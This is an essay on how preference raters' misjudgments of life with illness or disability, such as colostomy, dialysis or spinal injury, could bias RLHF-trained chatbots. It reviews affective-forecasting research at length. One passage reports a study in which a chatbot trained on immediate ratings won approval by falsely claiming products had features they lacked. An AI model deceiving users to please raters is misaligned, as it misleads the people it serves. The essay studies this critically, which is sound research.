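# When preference raters misjudge how other people's lives go

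## What preference raters are asked to judge

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called preference raters or annotators, to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The companies use large numbers of these picks to train their models. Often the better answer is the one with working code or the right date. But some questions are about what a person should do with their own life, and to choose between answers to those, a rater usually has to guess how that life will go. Psychologists call a prediction of how an event or condition will make someone feel an *affective forecast*. People who have never lived with an illness or disability tend to forecast a worse life with it than the people who have it report, which raises the question of whether raters who make this error pass it on to the AI.

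For example, a user with rectal cancer might ask a chatbot whether to accept an operation that would remove the tumour but leave a permanent colostomy. The end of the bowel would come out through an opening in the abdomen, and a bag worn on the skin would collect the stool. Another treatment would preserve the anus, but with a somewhat higher risk that the cancer returns. Answer A explains both treatments, adds that many people with a colostomy go back to work, sport and travel, and suggests talking to someone who has one. Answer B explains both treatments equally well, but warns that a permanent bag is a heavy loss and suggests pressing the surgeon on the alternative. The rater, who has never had a colostomy, has to choose between the two answers.

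### From a pick to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, revised November 2026), reproduces an early rating screen from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The rater holds a conversation with the model, receives two candidate replies and marks a preference on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which has no midpoint for a tie. The rater can also add notes and rate the conversation overall. Other projects use a five-point scale that allows ties.

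Anthropic, like others, then discarded most of that detail by reducing the eight points to a binary signal before fitting anything to them. For the colostomy question, the remaining record contains only the user's message, the two answers, and a mark that B won. That record would be the same whether the rater found B better organised or imagined life with a bag, recoiled, and chose the answer that took that reaction seriously.

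Engineers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to these records. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Engineers adjust the model, pair after pair, until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected (the formula comes in a later section). The fitted model can then score any number of answers that no rater has read. To train the chatbot, engineers have it produce answers, score them with the reward model, and use an algorithm to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

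Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one, so a rater who picks B has not strongly endorsed its gloomy view. But the reward model has to generalise from picks like this one, and a lean towards gloom in answers about colostomies could plausibly spread to answers about feeding tubes or wheelchairs.

### Text, value and forecast

The rater may have been judging the text, including whether the answer describes the surgery correctly and whether a frightened person could follow it. A rater can be wrong about that, and a colorectal surgeon could point out the mistakes.

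It might have been a value. The user has to weigh a better chance of survival against an intact body, and a rater who thinks that A gives the intact body too little weight has not made a mistake that anyone could correct with data. (Whether a stranger's values should count here is another matter.)

The pick might instead rest on a forecast, as when the rater expects someone with a colostomy to be miserable for years. Researchers can check that forecast by asking people with colostomies how they are doing, and it may be wrong. Only a forecast of this sort can be an affective-forecasting error.

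In practice, these reasons are hard to separate. "I'd rather risk the cancer than live like that" sounds like a value, but "like that" includes a forecast of what living with a colostomy would be like. One rough test is to give the rater good evidence about how people with colostomies actually fare and see whether the pick changes. If it does, the pick depended on a forecast. If the rater accepts the evidence and still prefers B, the reason lies in the values or the prose. Forecasts can also affect what looks like fact-checking. A rater who is sure that a colostomy ruins lives may mark A down as *inaccurate* because A mentions people going back to sport.

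Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to examine a related problem in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the signal when they disagree. They think this works tolerably when one answer is plainly better, but much less well on value-laden questions, where people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Raters even interpret "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. When the researchers dropped the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

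Their main checks test for inconsistency, though, such as a different answer to the same item on another day or in another wording. A rater who firmly believes that life with a colostomy is wretched will give the same answer each time and pass the check, even though the forecast is wrong.

Rating an answer probably often involves forecasting. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that in many settings an answer's helpfulness depends on what happens after the user acts on it, so a rater who judges right after reading has to predict the consequences. They then used such predictions to train a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers who could not see the products' features. A larger language model played both shopper and rater. The real score was −1 if the shopper bought something unsuitable, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they found the cheapest suitable product. As training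 on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that products had a screen resolution they lacked.

That is good evidence that, under RLHF, a response can win approval when it is read without benefiting the user later. It bears less directly on the colostomy case, because the rater there already has a false expectation, whereas the shopping chatbot created one. The raters whose choices trained the chatbot were also simulated.

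### Measuring how a life goes

To tell whether a forecast of someone's life was wrong, we need some measure of how that life went, and there are two different things we could measure. *Experienced utility* is how good a life is, judged by the feelings or satisfaction of the person living it. *Decision utility* is how good an option is, judged by what people choose or what they would give up for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew the distinction, and Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) examine its implications for health research in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*.

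Momentary mood reports get closest to experienced utility. Researchers contact people at random points in the day and ask how they feel. A less intrusive version asks people to recall the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt in each. The researchers might then subtract the average bad feeling from the average good one, or calculate the share of the day in which the strongest feeling was bad. *Life satisfaction* is a less precise measure, in which people rate their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10. That takes some reflection as well as feeling, so someone can report pleasant days and a disappointing life, or the reverse. Economists object to mood reports because people give up nothing by answering, which makes it hard to say whether one person's 7 equals another's.

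Health economists mostly score a state of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. One common method is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks someone to imagine, for example, living ten years with a colostomy and then dying, and to compare that with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent cannot choose between the two.

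Suppose (the figures are invented) that a respondent without a colostomy considers six healthy years as good as ten years with one. The score is then 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. A respondent who has a colostomy considers nine healthy years as good as ten with it, for a score of 0.9. The first respondent would give up four years of life to avoid the colostomy, and the second would give up one. For anyone using these scores to decide which treatments to fund, the value of ten years with a colostomy would differ by three healthy years per patient, depending entirely on whom the interviewer asked.

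Brazier and colleagues insist that the patient's 0.9 is still decision utility. The exercise requires someone with a long-standing illness to imagine full health, which they may not have known for years, then staying exactly as they are for a decade, and then dying. A visual analogue scale, on which people mark how good their health is along a line, is closer to present experience. But people favour round numbers, and the bottom of the line does not mean "dead" unless the researchers also ask where death belongs on it.

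In health economics, the standard scores for the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire that covers five dimensions such as mobility and pain, usually come from members of the general public who try to imagine each health state. The main argument for asking them is that the public pays for healthcare. An *outside rater*, meaning one who has never lived with the condition at issue, makes similar judgments for AI companies, but no one has made the case for using such raters.

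### Who does the judging in 2026

Human raters still supply a good deal of the data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on how to assess and pay annotators, reports that leading models rely on millions of human preference samples. Lambert says the exact mix of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that the leading labs guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Labs also have a financial reason to use AI instead, since one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI model's judgement costs less than a cent.

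Anthropic says in its system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 4.8 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". ConductAtlas reproduces the clause. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. These figures show that the human workforce remains large, but the 133 million is not a count of preference judgements, because most of the workers could converse freely with the models as well as rate fixed answers.

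Rating work is also shifting toward better-paid professionals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a marketing writer through two jobs for Mercor, a company that sells training data. In the first, she and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers, and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. In the second, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this better-paid tier as laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They count as experts because of their profession or degree. A surgeon who writes the checklist for the colostomy question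 knows the operation well but may not know what it is like to live with a bag in the third year.

The way raters are selected could make this worse. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and describes a field that treats annotators as interchangeable and picks them for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other annotators. A rater with a colostomy who disagrees with many raters without one would score badly on the last criterion.

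AI judges now do some of the rating, guided by written principles or checklists. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a principle from a written list, and its choice replaces a human rater's. With *rubrics*, an AI judge scores an answer against a checklist made for that particular question, which may come from a professional or another model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. But for questions like the colostomy one, human data may not have low bias. And to apply a principle such as "prefer the answer that better serves the user's well-being", the AI judge must still forecast how the user's life will go, and it learned about colostomies largely from what people have written.

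### The claim in three links

If a rater without a colostomy is too pessimistic about living with one, three things must be true for that pessimism to affect the chatbot's answers to users. No published study seems to have traced this kind of misprediction from a rater's judgment to a trained model's answers, so the evidence for each condition has to be considered separately.

1. Outsiders mispredict. Their forecasts of well-being differ from the well-being that affected people (those who live, or have lived, with the condition) go on to report. Researchers have measured this directly, and it is not uniform. Brazier and colleagues find that people with first-hand experience usually score poor health higher than the general public does, while some evidence on mental illness points the other way.

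2. Raters share the misprediction. If half the raters were too gloomy about colostomies and half too cheerful, their picks would roughly cancel out, and the reward model would pick up little beyond noise. A lean gets through only if most raters lean the same way. Studies of the public and of patients make that likely, but extending them to paid raters is an inference.

3. Training preserves it. Here the evidence comes from other kinds of rater error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, and that reward models absorbed the corrupted labels with no visible change in the standard metrics. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a reason why an error common to all the raters would be hard to spot: developers test a reward model on choices held back from the same pool of raters, so the test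 contains the error too. The same paper allows that later stages of training may dilute or override whatever the raters put in.

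## Why people mispredict how others will feel

A rater who has never had a colostomy has to imagine what living with one is like. That takes roughly four steps: picturing the condition, reacting to the picture, projecting the reaction into the future, and adjusting for the user being a different person. Psychologists have found mistakes at each step, and most of them make bad events look worse than they turn out to be. They call the result the *impact bias*, a tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect people's feelings. Much of the evidence comes from breakups, exams, elections and football games rather than illness, and people in these experiments usually forecast their own feelings. Applying the findings to a rater judging how a stranger with cancer will feel therefore takes some inference.

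### Picturing the condition

A phrase like "going blind" covers very different events. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) contrasts someone who slowly loses their sight to a congenital defect with someone who loses it suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. People tend to picture one version and forget that there are others. They may also get a wrong picture from their culture. The paper cites earlier research in which North Americans vastly overestimated how much distress women feel before menstruation. So a common belief about a condition can be wrong even when many people have experienced the condition themselves.

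Even an accurate picture of a colostomy leaves out most of the life of the person who has one. People give too much weight to whichever feature of a life they are thinking about, an error called the *focusing illusion* or *focalism*. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how a big win will feel and overlook the deadlines, car repairs and family visits that will also affect their mood. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) reviews a study by Schkade and Kahneman in which people in California and the Midwest reported almost the same life satisfaction, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians liked their weather better, but it mattered less to their lives than either group assumed.

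Some invented numbers show how large the error can get. Suppose that a colostomy affects 15% of someone's waking life, mainly the time they spend changing the bag or worrying about leaks. They feel 3 out of 10 during that time and 7 out of 10 otherwise, as they did before the operation. Their average is:

0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 7 = 6.4

A rater who weights the colostomy as if it affected 60% of waking life predicts:

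0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 7 = 4.6

The person has lost 0.6 points, but the rater predicts a loss of 2.4, four times as much. The rater knew exactly how good the affected and ordinary hours were, and was wrong only about how much weight to give each. In general, if ordinary hours score *b*, affected hours score *a*, and the condition takes up a share *w* of waking life, the loss is *w* × (*b* − *a*), so a rater who overestimates *w* fourfold also overestimates the loss fourfold.

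The illusion exaggerates a condition's effect less when the condition fills most of the day. If depression affects 60% of someone's waking life, a rater who assumes 60% is right, and one who assumes 30% underestimates the harm. Coleman argues that people underestimate how bad mental illness is partly because a mood disorder stays on a person's mind in a way that many physical disabilities do not.

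### Reacting to the change and projecting it forward

When a rater pictures a colostomy bag, the feeling that follows may well be about *getting* a colostomy rather than living with one. Brazier and colleagues point out that members of the public who read a description of blindness in a health survey may be responding to going blind rather than to being blind for years. The day of the bad news is easier to imagine than an ordinary day six years later.

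Patients may make the same mistake about being healthy. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) suggests that when dialysis patients imagine life without kidney disease, they may be imagining the relief of recovering, which would also fade.

The rater then has to predict how the reaction will change over time. Gilbert and colleagues think people often do this by imagining their first response and correcting it for the passage of time. Someone who imagines losing their job might picture themselves weeping at the news, then allow that they would eventually calm down. These corrections tend to be too small.

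People mispredict how others will feel partly because they underestimate *adaptation*, the return of well-being towards its earlier level after a lasting change. Some adaptation is practical, and Brazier and colleagues give the examples of learning to use a walking stick and giving up football for a sport that is easier on the knees. Some is psychological, as when people decide that an ex-partner was never right for them. Gilbert and colleagues call this tendency to make the best of things the *psychological immune system*. It works best when people do not notice it, so they fail to allow for it in their forecasts, an error known as *immune neglect*. Immune neglect should distort only forecasts about bad events, because people have little reason to talk themselves out of good feelings.

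Gilbert and colleagues ran six studies with more than a thousand people to test whether people overestimate how long their feelings will last. In one, students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through the breakup of a serious relationship predicted that their happiness would average 3.89 two months after one. The 36 whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, about the same as the forecasters' current average of 5.27. Students were much more accurate about a good event. Single students predicted almost exactly how happy they would be six months into a relationship.

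Some of the newly single students had presumably ended the relationship themselves, which weakens the breakup result. So the researchers turned to tenure, which assistant professors almost never want to be denied. The 33 assistant professors who made forecasts expected to average 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal. Seven people whom the university had turned down within the past five years reported 4.71. For years six to ten, the forecast was 4.97, and thirteen people who had reached that stage reported 5.23. The professors expected to recover, but more slowly than their predecessors apparently had. However, seven is a very small group, and in both studies one group made the forecasts and another reported the outcomes.

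Any of the mistakes described so far could explain those two results. Laboratory experiments in the same paper tested immune neglect more directly, using events such as rejection by a prospective employer. Some versions of an event were easier to rationalise than others, but forecasters predicted that the distress would last equally long either way.

Gilbert and colleagues also suggest that people sometimes brace themselves by expecting the worst. A rater has little reason to do that on a stranger's behalf, so this cause probably matters less for preference data.

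The focusing illusion and the neglect of adaptation can produce the same forecast. In the month after surgery, a colostomy might really take up 60% of someone's waking life. A rater who predicts 4.6 would be right about that month but wrong about the third year if that share has fallen to 15% by then.

### Adjusting for someone else

The students and professors were predicting their own feelings. Coleman suggests that people predict someone else's feelings by first asking how they would feel in that person's place. They then have to adjust for what they know about the other person, so one might expect more information to help.

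Lau, Morewedge and Cikara (2016), in *Overcorrection for Social Categorization Information Drives Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting*, found that knowing someone's social group can make people worse at predicting how that person will feel. In one of five experiments, Americans predicted how a "person", a "Democrat" or a "Republican" would feel after their party won or lost the Senate in the 2014 midterm elections. Other participants reported how they felt after the result. The researchers' poster gives a sample of 1,042, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Stereotypes Skew Our Predictions of Others' Pains and Pleasures* gives 859. Predictions for an unlabelled "person" were close to the reports, but predictions for someone with a party label were too extreme, even when the predictor belonged to the same party.

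The pattern held among 309 fans at the Harvard–Yale football game. It also held when 512 Democrats and Republicans imagined someone losing a word-search tournament, a loss that would send $200 to the other party. In the tournament experiment, people's forecasts for themselves resembled their forecasts for a "person".

Lau and colleagues investigated where the extra extremity came from by putting some forecasters under time pressure, in an experiment with 1,445 people. Time pressure made forecasts for people with a group label less extreme but didn't change forecasts for a "person". This suggests that people start with a guess about how anyone would feel, then make it more extreme to fit the group. In another experiment, forecasters ranked the partisan they had in mind as about average among 100 of that person's peers, so they thought an ordinary member of the party would be that upset, not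 just a fanatic.

None of these experiments involved illness or disability, and they asked about feelings right after an event, which leaves little time for adaptation. Still, "wheelchair user" is also a label, and a user who mentions a disability to a chatbot gives the rater that kind of label. If the rater associates disability with suffering, the adjustment would make the prediction even gloomier, while a stereotype of cheerful resilience would make it more positive. If the time-pressure result carries over, asking raters to think harder might not help, since the distortion appeared when people thought further about their first prediction.

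### The dispute over how researchers ask

In forecasting experiments, researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Once the event has happened, the researchers ask how people feel in general, without mentioning it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that this procedure exaggerates the bias. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take the first question to mean "How will you feel about losing?" Even if they answer that question correctly, the researchers will compare their answer with how they feel in general.

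Levine and colleagues tested the idea on students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. When the follow-up question didn't mention the election, supporters of John McCain, who lost, reported being much happier than they had predicted. The gap was 1.44 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. When the follow-up asked how happy they were about Barack Obama's victory, the gap was 0.05. A separate group of students answered the "in general" question about a future election, and 75% or 81% of them, depending on the wording of the options, said they had taken it to be about the result.

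To try to clear up the misunderstanding, they first asked students how they would feel about their exam grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, then asked how they would feel in general after the exam. Among students who did worse than they had expected, the gap between forecast and reported feelings fell from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale. Some of the remaining gap may also come from misunderstanding, because about a third of students in a follow-up study still misread the clarified question.

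Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. The average overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay. It was 0.37 when they asked about the event itself after a delay, 0.16 when they asked about general feelings immediately, and −0.01 when they asked about the event immediately. (The accurate forecasts for an unlabelled "person" in the Senate experiment fit this pattern, since they concerned feelings soon after the result.)

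Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis had left out contrary studies, misclassified and miscoded others, and averaged conditions meant to have opposite effects. Their corrections changed the −0.01 to 0.50. They also objected that some "delayed" questions came only a couple of minutes after the event, when people were surely still thinking about it.

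Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered that objection with an experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. People who had read a summary of a news story about a child's death predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, rating it 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers of the full story reported 4.33 immediately afterwards but only 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes, so even a very short delay can matter a lot. Levine and colleagues also pointed out that, even without the conditions Wilson and Gilbert thought should not have been averaged in, general questions after a delay still produced the largest overestimates.

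The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people underestimate adaptation, expect to think about an event more than they will, and overestimate its effect on their general well-being. They dispute how large that last error is and whether people also misjudge how they will feel while thinking about the event.

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, asked 643 students to predict separately how intensely they would feel about an exam grade two days after getting it, how often they would feel that way, and how much the grade would affect their mood. On nine-point scales, the students overestimated intensity by 0.36, frequency by 1.16 and the effect on mood by 0.55. The traditional question, which asks how people will feel "in general", produced an overestimate of 2.02.

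A second study followed 706 people through the 2016 US presidential election. They predicted the intensity of their feelings almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.04, but overestimated frequency by 1.37 and mood by 1.25 on eleven-point scales. The error about mood grew from 0.84 in the week of the election to 1.76 three weeks later, which is consistent with people adapting faster than they had predicted.

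In the colostomy example, these people would have been roughly right about the 3 out of 10 but badly wrong about the 15%. This supports a narrower version of the focusing illusion, in which people overestimate how much of their time an event will take up but don't necessarily exaggerate how bad it feels when they think about it. In both studies, people who most overestimated how often they would think about the event also tended to overestimate how often they would feel strongly about it.

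Lench and colleagues note that people can also underestimate how strongly they will feel when an experience includes something they could not picture. For example, people underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger. An outside rater who has never had severe chronic pain might underestimate it for a similar reason.

The possibility that people misread the question is less reassuring for preference data than for psychology. A rater comparing two answers about a colostomy has the bag in mind throughout, and nobody asks how the user will feel in general. A psychologist might score the rater's prediction as accurate if it matches how the user will feel *when thinking about the bag*. But if the rater chooses an answer as though the user's whole life will feel that way, the choice still rests on a mistake, and the user is no better off.

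### Which explanation fits illness

The neglect of adaptation holds up best in the dispute, since both sides accept it and the election study shows the error growing over time. It also has the strongest support in health research. Riis and colleagues compared healthy people's forecasts of life on dialysis with patients' actual moods, and they attribute most of the gap to healthy people's failure to foresee adaptation. They consider the focusing illusion a less plausible explanation, citing studies by Ubel and colleagues (2001) and Baron and colleagues (2003).

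The focusing illusion may still affect predictions about illness, but the evidence for it is much better for elections and football. One possible reason is that people soon turn to other concerns after a lost election, whereas dialysis happens three times a week, so people may be less wrong about how much of life it takes up.

It is harder to assess whether people confuse the transition into a state with the state itself, because Brazier and colleagues propose this explanation but do not test it. In the dialysis study, Riis and colleagues told most of their healthy participants to imagine they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, and the forecasts were still far too low. If this confusion contributed to the error, specifying a length of time did not eliminate it.

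## What studies of illness, disability and old age found

Researchers have tested outsiders' forecasts most directly for kidney dialysis. For most other conditions, they have had to rely on looser comparisons. For a few, including depression and dementia, outsiders seem to underestimate the harm rather than overestimate it.

### Dialysis and other long-term illness

People whose kidneys have failed can stay alive by having a machine filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours each time. They also have to follow a strict diet and drink very little.

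Sackett and Torrance (1978), in *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, wrote short scenarios describing the physical, social and emotional aspects of various health states and asked a random sample of the public to value them. On a scale from 0 to 1, healthy people rated a dialysis patient's quality of life at 0.39, while patients rated it at 0.56. The gap suggests that healthy people misjudge life on dialysis, but the public's scores also varied with the disorder's label and duration, and with the respondent's age and health. The scores may also combine how much people value a health state with how they expect life in it to go.

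Riis and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring mood. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. For a week, the device beeped at a random time within each 90-minute stretch of the day, approximately, and people rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy people also read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how they would feel living it. Their estimates averaged −0.38.

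The two groups' moods may have differed slightly even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Based on the published test result, the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.3 points. The healthy people's forecast was 1.2 points below their own measured mood, so they overestimated the harm at least threefold even if the true gap was 0.3.

A bigger worry is that the unhappiest patients may have refused to take part, which would make the average of 0.70 too high. Of 254 eligible patients, only 90 agreed (35%), and the final comparison used 49 of them. Riis and colleagues asked 126 of the refusers to rate their mood in a typical week. Most answered (79%), and they averaged 0.74. That is reassuring, although one question about a typical week is a cruder measure than a week of ratings prompted by beeps, and many patients said they were too tired to fill in the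 form. The study also left out patients with dementia and could not reach those who had already died or stopped treatment. Those who took part had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and all of them for at least three months, so the study provides little evidence about the first weeks of treatment.

Patients also erred, guessing that their mood would average 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, when healthy people reported only 0.83. Coleman describes a similar error in a study of kidney transplants by Smith and colleagues (2008). Patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 in the year after the operation, but afterwards they put the improvement at 15. Even 15 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that dialysis does people almost no harm. Perhaps it limits what patients can do more than it lowers their mood from hour to hour.

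The misjudgment found with dialysis seems to extend to other illnesses. Coleman also reports a study by Walsh and Ayton (2009) of people with diabetes, asthma, haemophilia, epilepsy or kidney disease. On a scale from 1 to 9, these patients rated their happiness at 5.9 and healthy people rated theirs at 6.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Healthy people expected the patients' rating to be 3.9. The figures pool five different illnesses, so they can't show whether people misjudge epilepsy more than asthma, for instance.

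### Disability

The widest gap in any of these studies was for spinal cord injuries. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) surveyed 153 nurses, doctors and emergency technicians at three US trauma centres and compared their answers with those of 128 survivors of injuries high on the spinal cord. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life after such an injury, while 86% of the survivors reported one. Asked to imagine having a severe injury themselves, 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of the survivors said they were. More than a fifth of the staff said they would want nothing done to keep them alive.

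The survivors' answers came from earlier research, and the comparison leaves out people who died, some of whom may have refused treatment. These problems seem unlikely to account for a gap of 69 percentage points. The result also gives some reason to doubt that professional raters will forecast better than lay ones. Trauma staff know a great deal about spinal injuries, but presumably they mostly meet patients in the first hours and rarely see them five years later.

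In *The disability paradox*, the best-known study of disability in general, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people at length, but no outsiders. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Whether they called their lives good or poor, the people interviewed said that their quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on their relationships with others. The term *disability paradox* now refers to the finding that many disabled people report a good life where outsiders expect a poor one.

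The 54.3% figure shows that a good life with a serious disability is common. It cannot establish how wrong outsiders are, because Albrecht and Devlieger assumed the outsiders' view without measuring it, and because nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not report a good life. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024), an Australian study, reports that a researcher named Koch doubted there was any paradox, since it is no mystery that disabled people with money, friends and ways of coping report good lives. It also cites evidence that some people's well-being falls when they become disabled and stays low, with steeper falls among those disabled when young or old than among those disabled in mid-life.

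Surveys of particular groups mostly fit the pattern. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (2021) describes earlier work in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of whom had some lasting disability, rated their health as good or excellent. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a 2023 review of 39 studies, found that adults with Down syndrome rated their own quality of life higher than people answering on their behalf did. The reviewers suggest that caregivers may misjudge these lives by comparing them with their own. They also suggest that adults with Down syndrome may have had too few experiences to compare theirs with, which would explain the gap without the caregivers being wrong.

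### When "worse on average" is a mistake

Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed 714 US doctors in seven specialties, with a response rate of 61%. They asked whether people with significant disability generally have a better, equal or worse quality of life than people without disability, and 82.4% said worse. The researchers consider this a sign that many doctors may hold biased views.

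That answer is not an error in itself, though. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found that disabled people aged 16 to 64 rated their life satisfaction at 6.5 out of 10 in the year to June 2021, compared with 7.6 for other people. They were also less happy the previous day (6.4 against 7.6) and more anxious (4.6 against 3.0). The pandemic does not explain the difference, since its figures for 2014 to 2019 show a similar gap in anxiety. A British doctor who answered "a little worse" would have matched the national statistics. The 82.4% combines that answer with "a lot worse", so we can't tell from it which doctors know the averages and which expect misery.

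A belief about the average can still mislead a rater, most obviously by being too extreme. A rater who expects disabled people to average 4 out of 10 is right that their average is lower than other people's, but greatly overestimates the gap, putting it at 3.6 points when the measured gap is 1.1.

A rater may also blame the impairment for dissatisfaction that has other causes. Only 53.5% of disabled people of working age in the UK had a job, compared with 81.6% of others, and they were less likely to own their home. Some of the difference in satisfaction probably comes from money and work, and a good answer to a disabled user might help with those. The average of 6.5 also mixes people with severe depression and people who use a wheelchair, because the official definition of disability covers any long-lasting physical or mental condition that limits daily activities. It may therefore be a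 poor guide to either group. Iezzoni and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their survey, which asked about disability in general and left each doctor to picture a particular kind.

A group with a lower average can still do as well as others in some parts of life. Belonging Forum's *2026 Belonging Barometer* (2026) found that 37% of disabled people said they often felt lonely, compared with 25% of other people. But the two groups were almost equally satisfied with their friendships, and disabled people were just as likely to know their neighbours well. A rater who knew only about the loneliness might expect poor friendships too.

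Suppose a user who has recently lost the use of their legs asks a chatbot what to expect. A rater can sensibly use the averages to prefer an answer that mentions a higher risk of loneliness and describes what people do about it. But a rater who prefers an answer that assumes this user will be lonely has turned a modest difference between groups into a prediction about one person.

### Do patients and the public score health differently?

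Health economists have run dozens of studies in which patients and other people score states of health, and two attempts to pool the results reached different conclusions. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. The average difference between patients' and the public's scores was about 0.01 or less, whether patients scored hypothetical states, like the public, or their own health.

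In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) combined 30 studies and found that patients gave scores 0.20 standard deviations higher, which researchers usually call a small difference. In studies using the time trade-off, the gap was 0.05, or half a healthy year in every ten. Peeters suggests that the earlier review may have missed the difference because it lacked newer studies and treated several results from the same study as independent.

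The small average hides a larger gap in studies where patients scored their own health. Their scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher in those studies, compared with 0.14 when both groups read the same description of a health state. In the time trade-off studies where patients scored their own health, the gap was 0.24, or 2.4 healthy years in every ten, not far from the three years in the invented colostomy example. However, the 0.24 figure comes from only three studies, and Peeters warns against making much of such subgroups.

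For preference data, the comparison with patients' ratings of their own health is more relevant, because the rater imagines a condition that the user actually has. A patient who reads a description of moderate pain and trouble washing may be imagining an unfamiliar life, just as a healthy person does. But patients' scores for their own health can be hard to compare with the public's, because the patient's health might be better than the description the public read, and the patient may mean something different by a given score, which the next section discusses. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* also found that own-health scores did not distinguish between patients on four kinds of dialysis, although scores based on the public's values did.

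Dolders and colleagues found no gap even when patients valued their own health, so their result can't be dismissed for comparing the wrong thing. Together, the two reviews make it unlikely that the public undervalues every illness by a wide margin. They don't rule out large errors about how patients *feel*, as in the dialysis study, because health scores mostly measure decision utility. A patient whose mood is normal may still be willing to give up a year of life to stop needing dialysis.

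Peeters also found that, on the visual analogue scale, professionals and people answering for patients gave scores close to the patients' own, while the general public's scores were 0.07 lower. The trauma staff, however, took a bleak view of spinal injury. Perhaps the kind of contact matters, and a nurse who sees the same patients for years learns something that an emergency doctor does not.

### Depression and pain

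Peeters left out studies of mental illness. That is a serious gap, because depression is where outsiders most plausibly err in the other direction.

Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, tested how people expect illness to affect five parts of life: activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and avoiding being a burden. They asked 62 people recruited in Sheffield to imagine six states of health and score each from 0 to 100 on all five. They then estimated how people in those states actually fare, using an online survey of 8,022 people in six countries, most of whom had a diagnosed illness. The two surveys used different scales, so the researchers could compare only the rank order of the six states.

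The Sheffield group ranked the states in the same order for every part of life, as if each state were simply good or bad overall, whereas the patients' order changed from one part of life to another. Expectation and experience disagreed on eight of 75 comparisons between pairs of states, or 11%. In 40 of the 75, one state was at least as bad as the other in every respect, so the right order was obvious. All eight disagreements were among the other 35, a rate of 23%.

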